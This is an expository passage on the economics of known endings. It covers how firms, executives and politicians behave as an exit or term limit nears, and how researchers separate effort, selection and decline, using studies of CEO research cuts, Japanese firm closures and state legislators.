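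Suppose a welder normally earns $40,000. She loses her job in March, earns $15,000 that year and takes a course in December. The next year she earns $38,000. If we compared only those two years, we would credit the course with a gain of $23,000, but she might have found work just as quickly without it.

*Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) states when such a comparison works, using a simplified version of a study by Ashenfelter and Card (1985). When only unemployed people enrol in a training course, a researcher can compare their change in employment with other people's only if the trainees' employment would have stayed the same without the course. This condition usually fails because many unemployed people find jobs anyway.

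The dip can mislead someone studying exits in the same way. Take the thousand companies again, and suppose that good and bad luck fall at random each year. The companies whose executives left earned 5.2% in the executives' final year and would earn 8.4% on average in the next, like all the others. Bad luck caused the poor year, which led to many of the departures, and earnings recovered because luck returned to normal. But an observer could conclude that the old executives had stopped trying, and take the recovery under their successors as confirmation.

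Real companies follow a similar path. Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2002), in *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance*, found that accounting performance relative to other firms deteriorates before a change of chief executive and improves afterwards. To allow for a natural rebound, they compared these companies with others in the same industry that had performed similarly beforehand. Du and Lin report that performance still improved relative to this group, so a return to normal luck probably does not account for the whole recovery. The rest could be due to better successors or to predecessors who had lost interest in the job.

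How much we can infer from a bad final year depends on how long its cause lasts. A temporary shock, such as losing a job, is weak evidence of what a person will earn later. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026) compared statistical estimates of training's effects with the results of 37 randomized trials. Two to five years after enrolment, the effects measured in the trials ranged from a loss of $1,188 to a gain of $27,303 in yearly earnings. The estimates differed from the trial results by only $569 on average. They were systematically wrong only in the year of enrolment, when they missed the sharp dip in earnings in programmes for adults.

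When the shock is temporary, an agent's longer record is therefore a better guide than her final year to how she would have performed if she had expected to continue. But the observer has to know that the shock was temporary. A bracket maker whose foreman is ill may recover by spring, while one whose customers have switched to glue will not. A researcher can watch for a recovery after a company replaces its chief executive, because the company stays in the data, but not after a firm closes.

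### What poor performance does not explain

Decline can explain why agents leave after a bad year, but it does not readily explain why their conduct before leaving should depend on their own pay or on who supervises them. Dechow and Sloan found, for example, that executives with more shares cut research less. *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee* (Liu and Liu, 2020) reports that Kalyta (2009) found accounting entries that raised reported profit before chief executives retired in cases where their pensions depended on the company's performance. A company's decline would not by itself limit such entries to those cases.

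Liu and Liu found a similar pattern involving board supervision in 13,606 yearly records of large American companies from 1998 to 2011. They compared chief executives' last two years before retirement with other years, controlling for profitability and the previous year's share return. Retiring executives were more likely to cut research where they held more power over the board and where the directors had served longer. This doesn't prove cheating, because powerful executives may run different kinds of company. But poor results alone don't easily explain why cuts were more likely under long-serving directors.

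Decline can also lead to cheating, because an agent in trouble may begin to expect an end that she did not expect before. Suppose the bracket maker expects ten more quarters of business from the furniture maker when her foreman falls ill. On the figures used earlier, switching to cheaper steel would gain her $20,000 against an expected loss of $38,100, so she stays honest. By summer her other customers have left and she expects to close in three quarters. The expected loss has fallen to $13,500, which is less than the gain, so switching is now profitable.

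The foreman's illness caused the closure, and the coming closure then caused the cheating. The furniture maker's ratings would show one continuous fall from the first cracked bracket to the last. Working out how much of that fall came from the illness and how much from the steel would require her steel invoices and the date she decided to close. The steep fall in German employment in the final year may likewise include layoffs that managers ordered once they knew they were closing.

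## The case that stopping investment is sensible

A manager who knows her business is closing has good reason to cut some spending, even if she means to keep every promise. A fruit grower who will clear her own land in two years should not plant apple trees that need five years to bear fruit. Her orchard may look neglected in its last seasons, but she loses no harvest by not planting them.

### The payback rule

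An investment costs money now and brings returns later. If an organization has a last day, any return due after that day never arrives. Returns that do arrive are worth less the later they come, because the owner could have earned interest on the money in the meantime. She should therefore invest only if the discounted returns that arrive before the end exceed the cost:

C < R/(1 + r) + R/(1 + r)² + … + R/(1 + r)ⁿ

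Here C is the cost, R the return each year, r the discount rate and n the number of years left.

Suppose the bracket maker can train an apprentice for $100,000, which would save her $30,000 a year starting next year. At a discount rate of 5%, the first year's saving is worth about $28,600 today, the second year's $27,200, the third's $25,900 and the fourth's $24,700.

| Years left | Value of the returns today | Gain or loss after the cost of 100 |
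|---|---|---|
| 5 | 130 | +30 |
| 4 | 106 | +6 |
| 3 | 82 | −18 |
| 2 | 56 | −44 |
| 1 | 29 | −71 |

She should train the apprentice if she has four years left before closing, but not if she has three, because the training would then cost her 18 more than it brought in. An outsider who saw her turn apprentices away three years before closing might mistake that for a loss of interest in the business.

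The rule applies only to money she has not yet spent. If she has already paid 80 of the 100, finishing the training costs 20, and even one year of savings is worth 29. A sensible owner will therefore keep finishing existing projects well after she has stopped starting new ones.

Anything she can sell at the end also counts as a return. A machine with the same cost and savings as the apprentice would also fall short by 18 with three years left, but if she can resell it for about 21 when she closes, it breaks even. She cannot resell an apprentice's skills, and half-finished research is hard to sell.

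Stopping investment can be sensible even if she does not know the closing date. Suppose the savings would last as long as the firm does, and each year the firm has a one in ten chance of closing before the next saving arrives. The expected savings are worth 180 today. If the chance of closing rises to one in five, they are worth only 96, and she should not spend the 100. A firm in trouble can therefore have good reason to cut training while its owner still hopes it will survive, so decline and wind-down often occur together.

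### Which activities should stop first

The rule also predicts the order in which a closing firm should drop its activities. Suppose the bracket maker can spend 100 on any of the following.

| Activity | Return | Fewest years left for it to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Research on a new product | 50 a year from the sixth year | 8 |
| Training an apprentice | 30 a year from the first year | 4 |
| New cutting tools | 60 a year from the first year | 2 |
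| Routine upkeep of the presses | 120 within the first year | 1 |

If she learns ten years ahead that she will close, she should start no research once fewer than eight years remain and train nobody once fewer than four remain. She should buy her last cutting tools two years before the end and continue routine maintenance into the final year. Even in the last month, an hour spent oiling a press is worthwhile if it prevents a breakdown the following week.

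The order in which activities stop depends on how quickly they pay, and the first to stop may be the most valuable to a firm with a long future. With twenty years ahead, the research in this example would return 407 and the apprentice 374.

A firm that winds down this way should have fewer new products planned and an aging workforce, but its current goods should stay as good as before. Its profit may rise for a while because it no longer pays for research. Neglected upkeep is harder to explain as wind-down, because an owner who stops oiling her presses a year before closing loses money by doing so, unless someone else will pay for the damage.

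### Firms that give up research and carry on

*Misallocation under the Shadow of Death* (Miyakawa, Oikawa and Ueda, 2022) presents a model in which firms stop research long before they close, although nobody cheats. It overlaps with an earlier model of competing firms in *Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics* (Ericson and Pakes, 1995). According to Doraszelski and Satterthwaite's summary, firms in the earlier model decide each period whether to stay in the industry and how much to invest, and then they compete for customers. A firm's "state" is everything about it that affects profits, such as its capacity, costs or product quality.

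In some states a firm neither invests nor leaves the market. Ericson and Pakes call this *coasting*. A coasting bracket maker fills her orders and keeps the profit but designs nothing new.

In *Empirical Implications of Alternative Models of Firm Dynamics* (1989), Pakes and Ericson assume that firms maximize the expected discounted value of their future cash flow, so a firm coasts in this sense only when further investment would not pay, not because it is slacking. They compare this model with another in which a firm cannot change how profitable it is and can only find out by trading, as a shop finds out whether its neighbourhood will support it. In data on Wisconsin firms from 1978 to 1986, one model fitted manufacturing and the other fitted retail trade. Coasting may therefore describe some industries well and others poorly.

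In Miyakawa and colleagues' model, a firm's sales depend on how productive it is compared with its rivals. The rivals keep improving, so a firm that doesn't improve loses sales every year. It can try to keep up through research, which costs the same whatever the firm's size and succeeds only occasionally. Miyakawa, Oikawa and Ueda (2023) fitted a version of the model to Japanese data in a revision of *Misallocation under the Shadow of Death*. In that version, research has a 3.7% chance of success each year. A success makes the firm 11% more productive, which in the model raises its sales by about 41%.

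Research is therefore worth more to a large firm. A success adds about $2 million to the yearly sales of a firm that sells $5 million, but only about $200,000 for a firm that sells $500,000, and the attempt costs both the same. Below a certain level of sales, called the research threshold in the model, the expected gain no longer covers the cost and the firm stops doing research.

A firm that has stopped research can still make money. It closes only when the money left from sales after paying its production workers no longer covers fixed costs such as rent. The sales level at which this happens is the exit threshold. In the fitted model, a firm keeps about 23% of its sales after paying those workers, so a firm with fixed costs of $100,000 a year stays open until its annual sales fall to about $430,000. After it stops research and before it closes, its sales shrink steadily as its rivals improve.

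The model gives the length of this decline as ln(ŝ/s̄)/θ, where ŝ is the research threshold, s̄ is the exit threshold and θ is the yearly rate at which a firm's relative sales fall once it stops research. In the Japanese data, the research threshold is about 4.08 times the exit threshold, and firms without research lose about 4% of their relative sales each year. A firm would therefore operate without research for ln(4.08)/0.04, or about 35 years, before exiting.

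Thirty-five years is too long to count as a final period, and a closure that far off has little to do with the decision to stop research. At an interest rate of 5%, it removes only about 4% of the value of any extra sales that research might bring. The firm stops mainly because it is too small to justify the cost. With five years left, the closure removes about 64% of that value. The approaching end therefore does more to explain why a coasting firm does not resume research than why it stopped, so only the later restraint is mainly wind-down in the sense used here.

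### Sales after research stops in Japan

Miyakawa and colleagues tested the model with records from a large Japanese credit-rating company, which cover 800,000 to 900,000 firms a year. They studied voluntary closures, which make up about 90% of the recorded exits, and left out bankruptcies and mergers. This sample suits the wind-down explanation because the owners chose to close.

A firm counted as having stopped research if it reported none for one or more years in a row, depending on the test. After one year without research, a firm had only a 0.33% chance of reporting any later. Before they stopped, these firms showed no clear decline in sales relative to firms that continued research, but their relative sales fell afterward.

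The model predicts this difference. Before firms stop research, some of their projects succeed and others fail, so the average changes little. Afterwards, there are no successes to slow the decline. But the timing does not prove that stopping research caused the fall. An owner who expects her customers to leave may cancel research first and later lose customers she would have lost anyway.

The last years before closure fit the model less well. In the model, a coasting firm loses ground at a constant rate. In the 2023 estimates, the sales of closing firms relative to others in their industry fell by about 3% between the sixteenth and fifteenth years before closure, but by about 14% between the second year before closure and the last. These figures come from somewhat different sets of firms, since few have such long records, but the decline clearly speeds up, which coasting alone cannot explain.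 Owners may turn down long orders once they have decided to close, and customers may leave when they hear of it. Cheating that drives customers away could also account for some of the extra fall.

Many owners of small Japanese firms are old, and they might shrink their businesses because they are tired. Miyakawa and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for firms whose owners were 65 or younger and found the same pattern.

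Miyakawa and colleagues also tested a prediction about second-hand equipment. An owner who can sell her machines for a good price has less reason to keep a weak firm open, so the model predicts a shorter decline between the end of research and exit. In Japanese industries where used equipment makes up more of investment, firms did tend to close while their sales were still larger. But they also gave up research at larger sales, and the decline between the two points was longer, not shorter. The researchers suggest that resale makes machines a better purchase than research. The payback rule supports this explanation, although they offered it only after seeing the result.

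### Rational for the firm but wasteful for the economy

A decision is *rational* for a firm if it serves the owners best. It is *efficient* if no other choice would bring larger total gains for everyone affected. In the model of Miyakawa and colleagues, firms always act rationally, yet they give up research too early for the economy as a whole.

The two standards differ because a firm earns money by being ahead of its rivals, who catch up, while the public benefits from the improvement itself, which lasts. Suppose a successful project would be worth $100,000 in its first year. The owner's advantage fades by 4% a year, so at 5% interest the project is worth about $1.1 million to the owner, even if the firm never closes. The public's benefit does not fade, so it is worth $2 million. If the project costs $1.5 million, the owner is right to refuse it, but the economy misses a net gain of $500,000.

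Little of the waste seems to come from weak firms that stay open too long. When Miyakawa and colleagues calculated the best outcome for the economy, the exit threshold hardly changed, while the research threshold fell a great deal. The best outcome also has more new firms, because new firms build on the knowledge of earlier ones and add to what later ones can use, but earn nothing for that contribution. With more research and more new firms, yearly growth would be about one percentage point higher. Subsidies that keep weak firms open prolong the decline, but changing them altered yearly growth by only about 0.01 percentage points.

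An inefficient wind-down is therefore not a sign of opportunism. The public would have gained from the research, but the firm had not promised anyone that it would do it.

### Research cuts that may serve shareholders

The payback rule alone cannot justify the research cuts that Dechow and Sloan found before chief executives leave. A company usually continues after its chief executive retires, so its shareholders should count returns that arrive after she leaves. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* offers another reason why such cuts could benefit shareholders.

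The paper argues that, because research budgets are public, an executive who wants to profit at the shareholders' expense does better to exploit something they cannot see, such as her knowledge of a project's chances.

Suppose a new drug is equally likely to be worth $200 million or nothing. The retiring executive has an even chance of learning the outcome before she leaves, and she announces good news but keeps quiet about bad news. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether she is hiding a failure or hasn't learned the outcome. There is a one-third chance that she is hiding a failure and a two-thirds chance that she hasn't learned the outcome, so investors value the drug at about $67 million. An executive who knows that the drug has failed can then sell her shares at a price that includes about $67 million for a worthless project.

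Her silence also harms the company after she leaves, because her successor knows only what she disclosed and may keep spending on the failed drug. If the project were half as large, her silence would keep the company's value only $33 million higher, so she would gain less from hiding the failure. She would also have less reason to spend time looking for news that she could disclose selectively. In the paper's model, shareholders are therefore better off with a smaller research budget just before she retires. The cut is worthwhile even if she owns the whole company, because she is about to sell it. It is unnecessary if she must disclose everything she knows or is forbidden to disclose anything.

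The paper's example is the drug company Eli Lilly. In late 2007, shortly before its chief executive Sidney Taurel retired, the company published good news about six drugs it planned to launch. Its research spending had fallen from 20.75% of revenue in 2005 to 18.76% in 2007, and it rose to 21.13% under his successor. This sequence fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because it concerns only one company and because research also falls as a share of revenue when revenue grows faster than the research budget.

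Dechow and Sloan found smaller research cuts where executives owned more stock, which fits poorly with this explanation. In the disclosure model, an executive hides bad news because her wealth depends on the share price when she leaves, so one would expect larger cuts where she owns more stock. The finding and the model could still be consistent if the executives with large stakes kept their shares after retiring, since they would then bear the loss when the bad news came out.

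Even if the disclosure explanation is right, the executive may still have behaved badly. Under that explanation, shareholders accept less research as a precaution, because more research would give her more to gain by misleading investors. An observer who looked only at the budget would miss the cheating in her announcements.

### Obligations to other people

An owner can use the payback rule to decide how to spend her own money, but the rule does not release her from what she owes to others. Suppose the bracket maker agreed in her workshop lease to keep the roof sound. With three years left, a repair that costs 100 would save her only 82 in heating and spoiled stock, but she would still have to make it. She would also have to service a leased press if she had promised to return it in good order.

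If she ignored her promises, the same arithmetic would justify the cheaper steel. With four quarters left, good steel costs an extra $20,000 and prevents an expected loss of only $17,600, so it fails the payback test, as training an apprentice does with three years left. But the furniture maker has already agreed to pay for sound brackets, and nobody has paid her to train an apprentice.

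## The case that leavers were different all along

Owners who cheat and owners who wind down both change their behavior because they are about to leave. But if weaker owners leave more often than stronger ones, leavers will score worse than stayers even when nobody's behavior has changed.

Suppose fifty strong agents have scored 110 points every year and fifty weak ones have scored 90. In one year, 80% of the weak agents and 20% of the strong ones leave. The leavers are forty weak agents and ten strong ones, so they average 94 that year. The stayers are ten weak agents and forty strong ones, so they average 106. An observer who has only that year's scores sees the leavers 12 points behind, though no agent's score has changed.

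A gap appears even when exits are rarer. If 8% of the weak agents and 2% of the strong ones leave, the leavers average 94, because four out of five of them are weak. The stayers average only about 100, because most of the weak agents stay, so the gap is about 6 points.

### When the better agents stay to the end

In politics, selection often works in the other direction, because only politicians who win re-election reach a second term. Suppose the same hundred agents are politicians who may serve two terms, and they average 100 in their first. Voters then remove forty of the weak ones and, by mistake, ten of the strong ones. The fifty who remain would average 106 if they kept working as before. But they have no further election to win, so each works less hard and loses 6 points, and their last-term average is 100.

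The newcomers who take the other fifty seats also average 100. An observer who compares politicians in their last term with newcomers finds no difference and may conclude that a last term does no harm, although each of these politicians did 6 points worse because of it. In the equation that splits the gap in two, the effect of the known end is −6 and the gap that existed anyway is +6.

### Voters who keep like-minded politicians

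Selection may also remove the temptation to cheat. Lott and Reed (1989), in *Shirking and sorting in a political market with finite-lived politicians*, analysed a political market in which voters do not know exactly what a politician wants. Over time, voters remove the politicians whose aims differ most from their own. Those who survive to a last term want roughly what the voters want, so they have little reason to act differently when they no longer face re-election. Lott and Reed call this a potential solution to the last-period problem. In the extreme case, people who would shirk do not run.

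Suppose half of all new legislators share their voters' aims and half do not. At each election, voters catch and remove 40% of the second group and none of the first. The second group then makes up 38% of the remaining legislators after one election and about 7% after five. A researcher who studied legislators retiring after five re-elections would find very little misconduct in their last terms, even though half of those who first took office would have misbehaved if they could.

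Lott and Reed warn researchers that a snapshot of everyone in office overrepresents politicians who shirk little or not at all, compared with a study that follows politicians over time. In the example, a legislator with different aims lasts two and a half terms on average. If like-minded legislators serve ten terms, a snapshot contains four of them for every legislator with different aims, even though equal numbers of each entered office.

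Bronars and Lott (1997), in *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?*, tested a version of this idea with donors in place of voters. American unions, companies and other interest groups give money to politicians through political action committees. Members of Congress who receive union money tend to vote as unions wish, either because the money buys their votes or because unions support people who already agree with them. Most of the money stops in a retiring member's last term. If it had been buying votes, the member's voting should then change.

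The study covers the 661 members of the House of Representatives who served at least two terms between 1977 and 1990, of whom 91 retired. Bronars and Lott left out the last terms of 28 members who died in office, because those members may not have known the term would be their last. Among retiring members who had received union money, the average amount fell from $20,200 to $3,300 (in 1982 dollars) in the last term.

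Interest groups score members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote as the group wishes. Bronars and Lott found that among retiring members whose union money had fallen by more than half, the average score from the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, rose by 0.14 points. Most of the other comparisons also showed no significant link between lost money and changed votes. In the clearest exception, each $1,000 that a retiring member lost from a national security group was associated with a fall of 1.36 points in that group's score. But retiring members who had received its money lost only about $700 on average, which implies a fall of about one point.

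These results fit sorting better than vote-buying, but a moderate change could have gone undetected. The margin of error on the union figure allows for an average shift of about 5 points in either direction. Members also choose when to retire, and they do not all know at the start of a term that it will be their last. On average they announced their retirement about a year before the election, and an earlier survey suggests they had decided about eight months before that. Bronars and Lott adjusted for the date of the announcement and still found little support for vote-buying.

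Unchanged votes could also mean that neither voters nor donors had ever restrained these politicians. Bronars and Lott respond by citing earlier research, which found that members vote less often in their last term. If members had been doing as they pleased all along, their attendance should not have fallen. Together, the findings suggest that voters can select politicians who agree with them, but that even like-minded politicians will skip some of the work once they no longer need support.

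### Governors who could not run again

Many American states limit how many terms in a row a governor may serve. Besley and Case (1995) used these limits to test whether governors make less effort when they cannot run again. They counted low taxes and spending as signs of effort. In the 48 contiguous states between 1950 and 1986, yearly state spending per person was $14 higher (in 1982 dollars) under governors who could not run again, and taxes were $7 higher. The difference in total taxes fell just short of statistical significance.

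When Besley and Case extended the data to the mid-1990s in a later paper, they found the effect had faded away. They suspected some factor missing from their analysis had changed how these governors behaved.

Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2006), in *Accountability, Selection, and Term Limits*, proposed that the kind of governor had changed instead. Besley and Case had put all governors who could not run again into one group. Some were in their first term, in states that allowed only one, and others had been re-elected to a second. At the start of the period, 70% of the group were first-term governors. Many states then replaced their one-term limits with two-term limits, and by the end only 5% were in a first term and the rest had been re-elected.

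The group also changed because some states that had never limited their governors' terms adopted two-term limits during the period. These states had comparatively small governments for their income and population, so adding them to the group also made governors in a last term look thriftier, even if no governor spent less.

Researchers can also use the change from one-term to two-term limits to separate effort from ability. In the earlier example with a hundred politicians, newcomers who may run again average 100. Under a one-term limit, newcomers could not run again, so they would slacken by 6 points and average 94. Second-term politicians who cannot run again slacken too, but they average 100 because they are better to begin with. The 6-point difference between the two groups of newcomers is the effect of effort, because they differ only in whether they can run again. The 6-point difference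 between the one-term newcomers and the second-term politicians is the effect of ability, because neither group can run again.

Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, made both comparisons in the 14 states that switched from one-term to two-term limits, with data from 1950 to 2000. They estimated this equation:

performance = α₁ × (first term, may run again) + α₂ × (second term, may not run again) + controls

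Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the governor and 0 otherwise, so α₁ and α₂ measure differences from first-term governors who could not run again. α₁ measures what Alt and colleagues call accountability, the extra effort governors make when they want to win another election, and α₂ measures competence. The regression also controls for lasting differences between states, events that affected all states in a given year, each state's own trend, and factors such as income and party control.

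| Difference from first-term governors who could not run again | First term, could run again (effort) | Second term, could not run again (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | about 4.8% lower | about 4.1% lower |
| Taxes per person | about 3.9% lower | about 3.0% lower |
| Interest rate on state borrowing | 0.058 percentage points lower | 0.068 percentage points lower |
| Yearly economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher |

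All of these differences are statistically significant except the second one for growth. Growth in these states averaged 2.4%, so the effect of effort on growth is about a quarter of that.

The estimates for effort and competence are similar in size, which could explain why Besley and Case's result faded. When 70% of the governors who cannot run again are in their first term, the figures in the table imply that the group spends about 3.6% more than first-term governors who can run again. When only 5% are in their first term, the difference falls to about 0.9%. The loss of effort is the same in both cases, but voters tend to reelect more competent governors, whose competence offsets more of the loss as their share of the group grows.

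A state might have changed its law because of its governor. If voters changed the law to let a popular governor run again, a strong performer would join the group eligible for reelection, and the estimated effect of effort would be too large. Alt and colleagues repeated the analysis without the governors who were in office when the rule changed. The estimates for taxes barely changed, and the others grew. The differences in borrowing costs more than doubled, to about 0.14 percentage points for both effort and competence.

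Two-term limits might also attract better candidates, because the job can last longer. In that case, second-term governors would look better partly because better people had run. New governors had more political experience after the change, but the increase was less than two years and not statistically significant.

Alt and colleagues also compared second-term governors in states with two-term limits to those in states with no limit. All had won re-election, but only those in states without limits could run again. Under term-limited governors, borrowing cost about 0.12 percentage points more and taxes were about 3% higher, though the tax difference is only weakly significant. The differences in spending and growth were not significant. The evidence that governors make less effort in a last term is therefore less consistent in this comparison than in the states that changed their term limits.

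Voters seem to remove weaker governors. In states with a two-term limit or no limit, taxes were about 2.5% higher and growth about 0.7 percentage points lower under first-term governors who did not win re-election than under those who did. Some of the governors who did not win may have been unlucky, since a factory closure can slow a state's growth and cause a capable governor to lose the election.

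Low taxes and spending are debatable signs of good performance. The 2006 draft by Alt and colleagues points out that not all voters want a small budget. A governor who no longer needs votes might raise taxes to repair bridges that earlier governors neglected. The results for growth and borrowing costs are less open to this objection.

The competence estimates also mix selection with experience. A second-term governor has won re-election, but she has also had a full term to learn the job. Alt and colleagues could not separate the two, because nobody gets a second term's experience without winning re-election. They suggest looking for governors who unexpectedly got the chance to run again, for example because a court struck down a term limit.

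Boetti, Franzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Separating the Accountability and Competence Effects of Mayors on Municipal Spending*, applied the same approach to 1,203 Italian municipalities between 1998 and 2015. Italian mayors may serve only two terms, but a deputy can run to succeed the mayor, which gives the outgoing team a reason to keep performing. Boetti and colleagues found no significant effect of this incentive on spending, but they did find an effect of competence, since first-term mayors who had already held executive office spent less than those who had not. This suggests that experience matters, but voters had already seen how the experienced mayors' administrations performed, so selection may also have contributed.

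### Research spending at different companies

Selection can also produce an apparent fall in research spending before chief executives retire, because companies with older executives may always have spent less. In the master's thesis *The CEO career horizon problem*, Lammertink (2022) describes two reasons Cazier gave for distrusting comparisons between executives. The first is that companies that do a lot of research tend to hire executives with more years left in their careers. The second is survivorship. Executives have to keep the job for a long time to retire from it, so those a researcher sees in their last years are not typical of everyone who has held such a job.

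According to Lammertink, Cazier accepts that finding no cut in research spending among executives followed over time doesn't rule out an effect of approaching retirement. For example, some executives may cut spending while others raise it, and the average would hide both changes.

Lammertink compared several methods using data on 290 large American companies between 2010 and 2020. Comparisons across companies supported the usual predictions that executives' shares and stock options affect how they respond to a short career horizon, but that support disappeared when he allowed for lasting differences between companies. When he followed each executive at the same company, research spending rose as retirement approached. The rise is weak evidence because this is a student's work on one decade of data. But it illustrates how much the result can depend on whether a researcher compares different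 people or the same person at different times.

### Comparing an agent with its own past

The simplest way to deal with lasting differences is to compare each agent's final year with its own earlier years. An agent's score in any year can be written as a sum:

score = usual level + general conditions that year + the agent's own luck or trouble + effect of a known end

An agent's usual level is the same every year, so it cancels out when the agent's earlier average is subtracted from its final score. In the first example, the leavers averaged 94 both before and during their final year, so the change is zero rather than the apparent loss of 12 points. In the election example, the politicians who reached a last term fell from an average of 106 in their first term to 100 in their last, a loss of 6 points that was previously hidden.

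Subtracting the stayers' decline from the leavers' removes the effect of a shock that hit both groups equally, but not the effect of trouble that struck only the leavers. Suppose the closing suppliers fall from 90 to 82 in a recession year, while the stayers fall from 110 to 105. If the recession hits both groups equally, it accounts for 5 of the leavers' 8 lost points. The other 3 could come from knowing the end was coming, or from a problem only the leavers had, such as a foreman's illness.

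The comparison can also mislead because agents often reach their last term by having done well in an earlier one. Suppose a hundred equally able governors would each average 100, but luck adds 10 points to half of their first-term scores and takes 10 from the other half. Voters re-elect the fifty who scored 110. In their second term luck is again as likely to help as to hurt, so they average 100. Their scores fall by 10 points on average, though none of them has slackened. Second-term governors who could run again would show the same fall if voters had chosen them the same way, so they make a better comparison than the term-limited governors' own first terms.

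Agents also age as their exits approach. In *CEO's Age and the Performance of Closely Held Firms*, Belenzon, Shamshur and Zarutskie (2019) followed private, owner-managed firms in three Western European countries. As a chief executive aged, the firm invested less, grew more slowly and earned less profit, but was more likely to survive. An older owner may invest less because she will retire soon or because she has become more cautious, and comparing her with her younger self cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers could learn more by comparing owners of the same age who expect to retire at different times.

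Some agents have no suitable past to compare with. A governor under a one-term limit knows from the first day that she cannot run again, so no part of her record as governor shows what she would do with another election ahead. A supplier who secretly decided three years ago to close presents a similar problem, because an observer who treats her last two years as normal is comparing one part of the wind-down with another.

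### When some records are missing

All of these comparisons become less reliable when records disappear, as they did for some departed eBay sellers, because the agents whose records are missing may differ from the rest. A buyer may have deleted the files of its worst suppliers, or the best suppliers may have moved to another customer and taken their records with them.

An observer can still work out how much the missing records could matter. Suppose a buyer scores its suppliers from 0 to 120, and a hundred of them leave. The buyer has final-year scores for eighty of the leavers, which average 94, and for all the stayers, which average 106. The leavers' true average is about 75 if the other twenty all scored 0, and about 99 if they all scored 120. So whatever the missing scores were, the leavers averaged between 7 and 31 points lower than the stayers.

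The conclusion gets weaker as more records go missing. If the buyer had scores for only fifty of the hundred leavers, again averaging 94, the true average could be anywhere from 47 to 107, so the leavers might have done slightly better than the stayers. In this example, the observer can no longer be sure that the leavers were behind once more than about 46% of their records are missing.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the buyer never keeps a supplier that scores below 70, and none has ever scored above 110, the average for the hundred leavers, twenty of whom have no record, must lie between about 89 and 97. But the observer has to justify these limits. A supplier that expects to close might well score below 70 for the first time, and that is the kind of change the observer is trying to detect.

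The same method is much less useful for explaining why the leavers scored badly, because there is no record of what any of them would have scored without the known end. Even with complete records and a final-year average of 94, their average without the known end could have been anything from 0 to 120. The known end could therefore have lowered their average by as much as 26 points or raised it by as much as 94.

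## Does a known end change behaviour by itself?

The best way to test whether a known end changes behaviour is to study ends that don't depend on performance, such as legal term limits. If a legislator slackens in her last permitted term, her poor results cannot have caused the end, because the law fixed it years before.

Few company executives face a limit of this kind, so researchers have studied what executives do when an accounting rule or an old contract lets them cash in part of their pay earlier. This is a weaker substitute because an executive who can sell her shares sooner may still keep her job for many years.

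### State legislators in their last permitted term

The studies of governors had to compare different people. Some American states let legislators serve three or more terms before a limit applies, so researchers can compare the same legislator's behaviour when she could run again and when she could not. In *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, Fouirnaies and Hall (2018; final version published 2022) collected records of about 6,200 legislators in 14 such states, covering some 780,000 bills and 16 million individual votes.

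As with the governors, voters tended to keep the better legislators. Those who reached the limit had been more productive in their first term than those who did not. Fouirnaies and Hall therefore compared each legislator's last permitted term with her earlier terms, and adjusted for changes in productivity among colleagues in the same chamber who could still run.

The productivity measure combines the bills a legislator sponsors, the share of recorded votes she casts and her committee work. For each committee, she gets one point as an ordinary member, two as vice chair and three as chair. Productivity fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the last permitted term, and all three parts declined.

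| Measure | Usual level | Change in the last permitted term |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded votes missed | about 10% | 2.7 percentage points more |
| Bills sponsored | 27 | 1.3 to 1.6 fewer |
| Committee points | 3.8 | about 0.3 fewer |

A legislator with 1,000 votes to cast would miss about 127 instead of 100. These changes are modest, and party leaders may have caused some of the fall in committee work, since they have reason to give seats to members who will run again. A legislator has more control over whether she turns up to vote than over her committee assignments.

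The comparison has two weaknesses. Colleagues who can still run have served fewer terms. If newcomers improve quickly while veterans have little left to learn, veterans' relative performance would fall even without a term limit. The newcomers also know that their own limit is coming and may already be holding back. Fouirnaies and Hall dealt with both problems by adding legislators from New York and Texas, which have no term limits, and matching them by number of terms served. This made the estimated fall much larger. Other ways of allowing for experience made it somewhat smaller, but it remained statistically significant.

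Productivity also fell more in states that ban a legislator from the office for life than in states that only make her sit out a term. The 2018 draft also looked at legislators who reached a limit, sat out, returned and reached it again. Their activity fell much more the last time than on earlier occasions. A legislator's fixed traits cannot explain that difference, but someone who has tired of politics might both work less and decide not to return.

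### Votes and answers to voters

Fouirnaies and Hall found that legislators in their last permitted term worked less, but their voting did not shift systematically towards either the extremes or the centre. Interest groups' ratings of these legislators, on subjects such as guns, taxes and abortion, mostly moved by less than one point out of 100. The averages would miss changes in opposite directions, such as some members of a party moving left while others moved right.

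An earlier study of Congress, Vanbeek's *Does the Decision to Retire Increase the Amount of Political Shirking?* (1991), reached a similar result. It used voting records from 1977 and 1978, and measured shirking as the part of a member's voting that a statistical model left unexplained. Several versions of the test gave no evidence that shirking changed once a member had decided to retire. This is a weaker design than a term limit because members choose to retire, but using the date of the decision helps to separate the decision's effects from a member's older habits.

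Departing legislators are more likely to reduce their effort than to change how they vote, as Bronars and Lott's work on Congress also suggests. But knowing the end is near does not seem to reduce everyone's effort. In *Beyond the last term* (2026), Frank, Maaser and Stadelmann studied whether members of the German Bundestag, who face no term limit, answered questions that citizens sent through a public website between 2005 and 2021. Members who were not running again answered less, but only after they had announced that they were leaving. Their absences from debates also became most evident after the announcement.

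Members who left because of age or ill health showed no statistically significant decline. The decline came from those who had lost support in their party or were moving to another career. All of these members knew they would not face the voters again, so that knowledge alone cannot easily explain the difference. Frank and colleagues argue that politicians lose motivation when they lose party support they had expected. Those leaving for another job may be busy preparing for it.

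Age-related retirements may also hide a horizon effect. A member who has planned for years to retire at 67 may have reduced her effort long before she announces it, in which case her effort would not change at the announcement.

### Executives who could sell their shares sooner

Companies often pay executives partly in shares and in *options*, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. An executive usually has to wait several years before an option *vests*, meaning that she can use it and sell the shares she receives. An executive who can sell soon has more reason to care about this year's share price and less to care about the price in five years.

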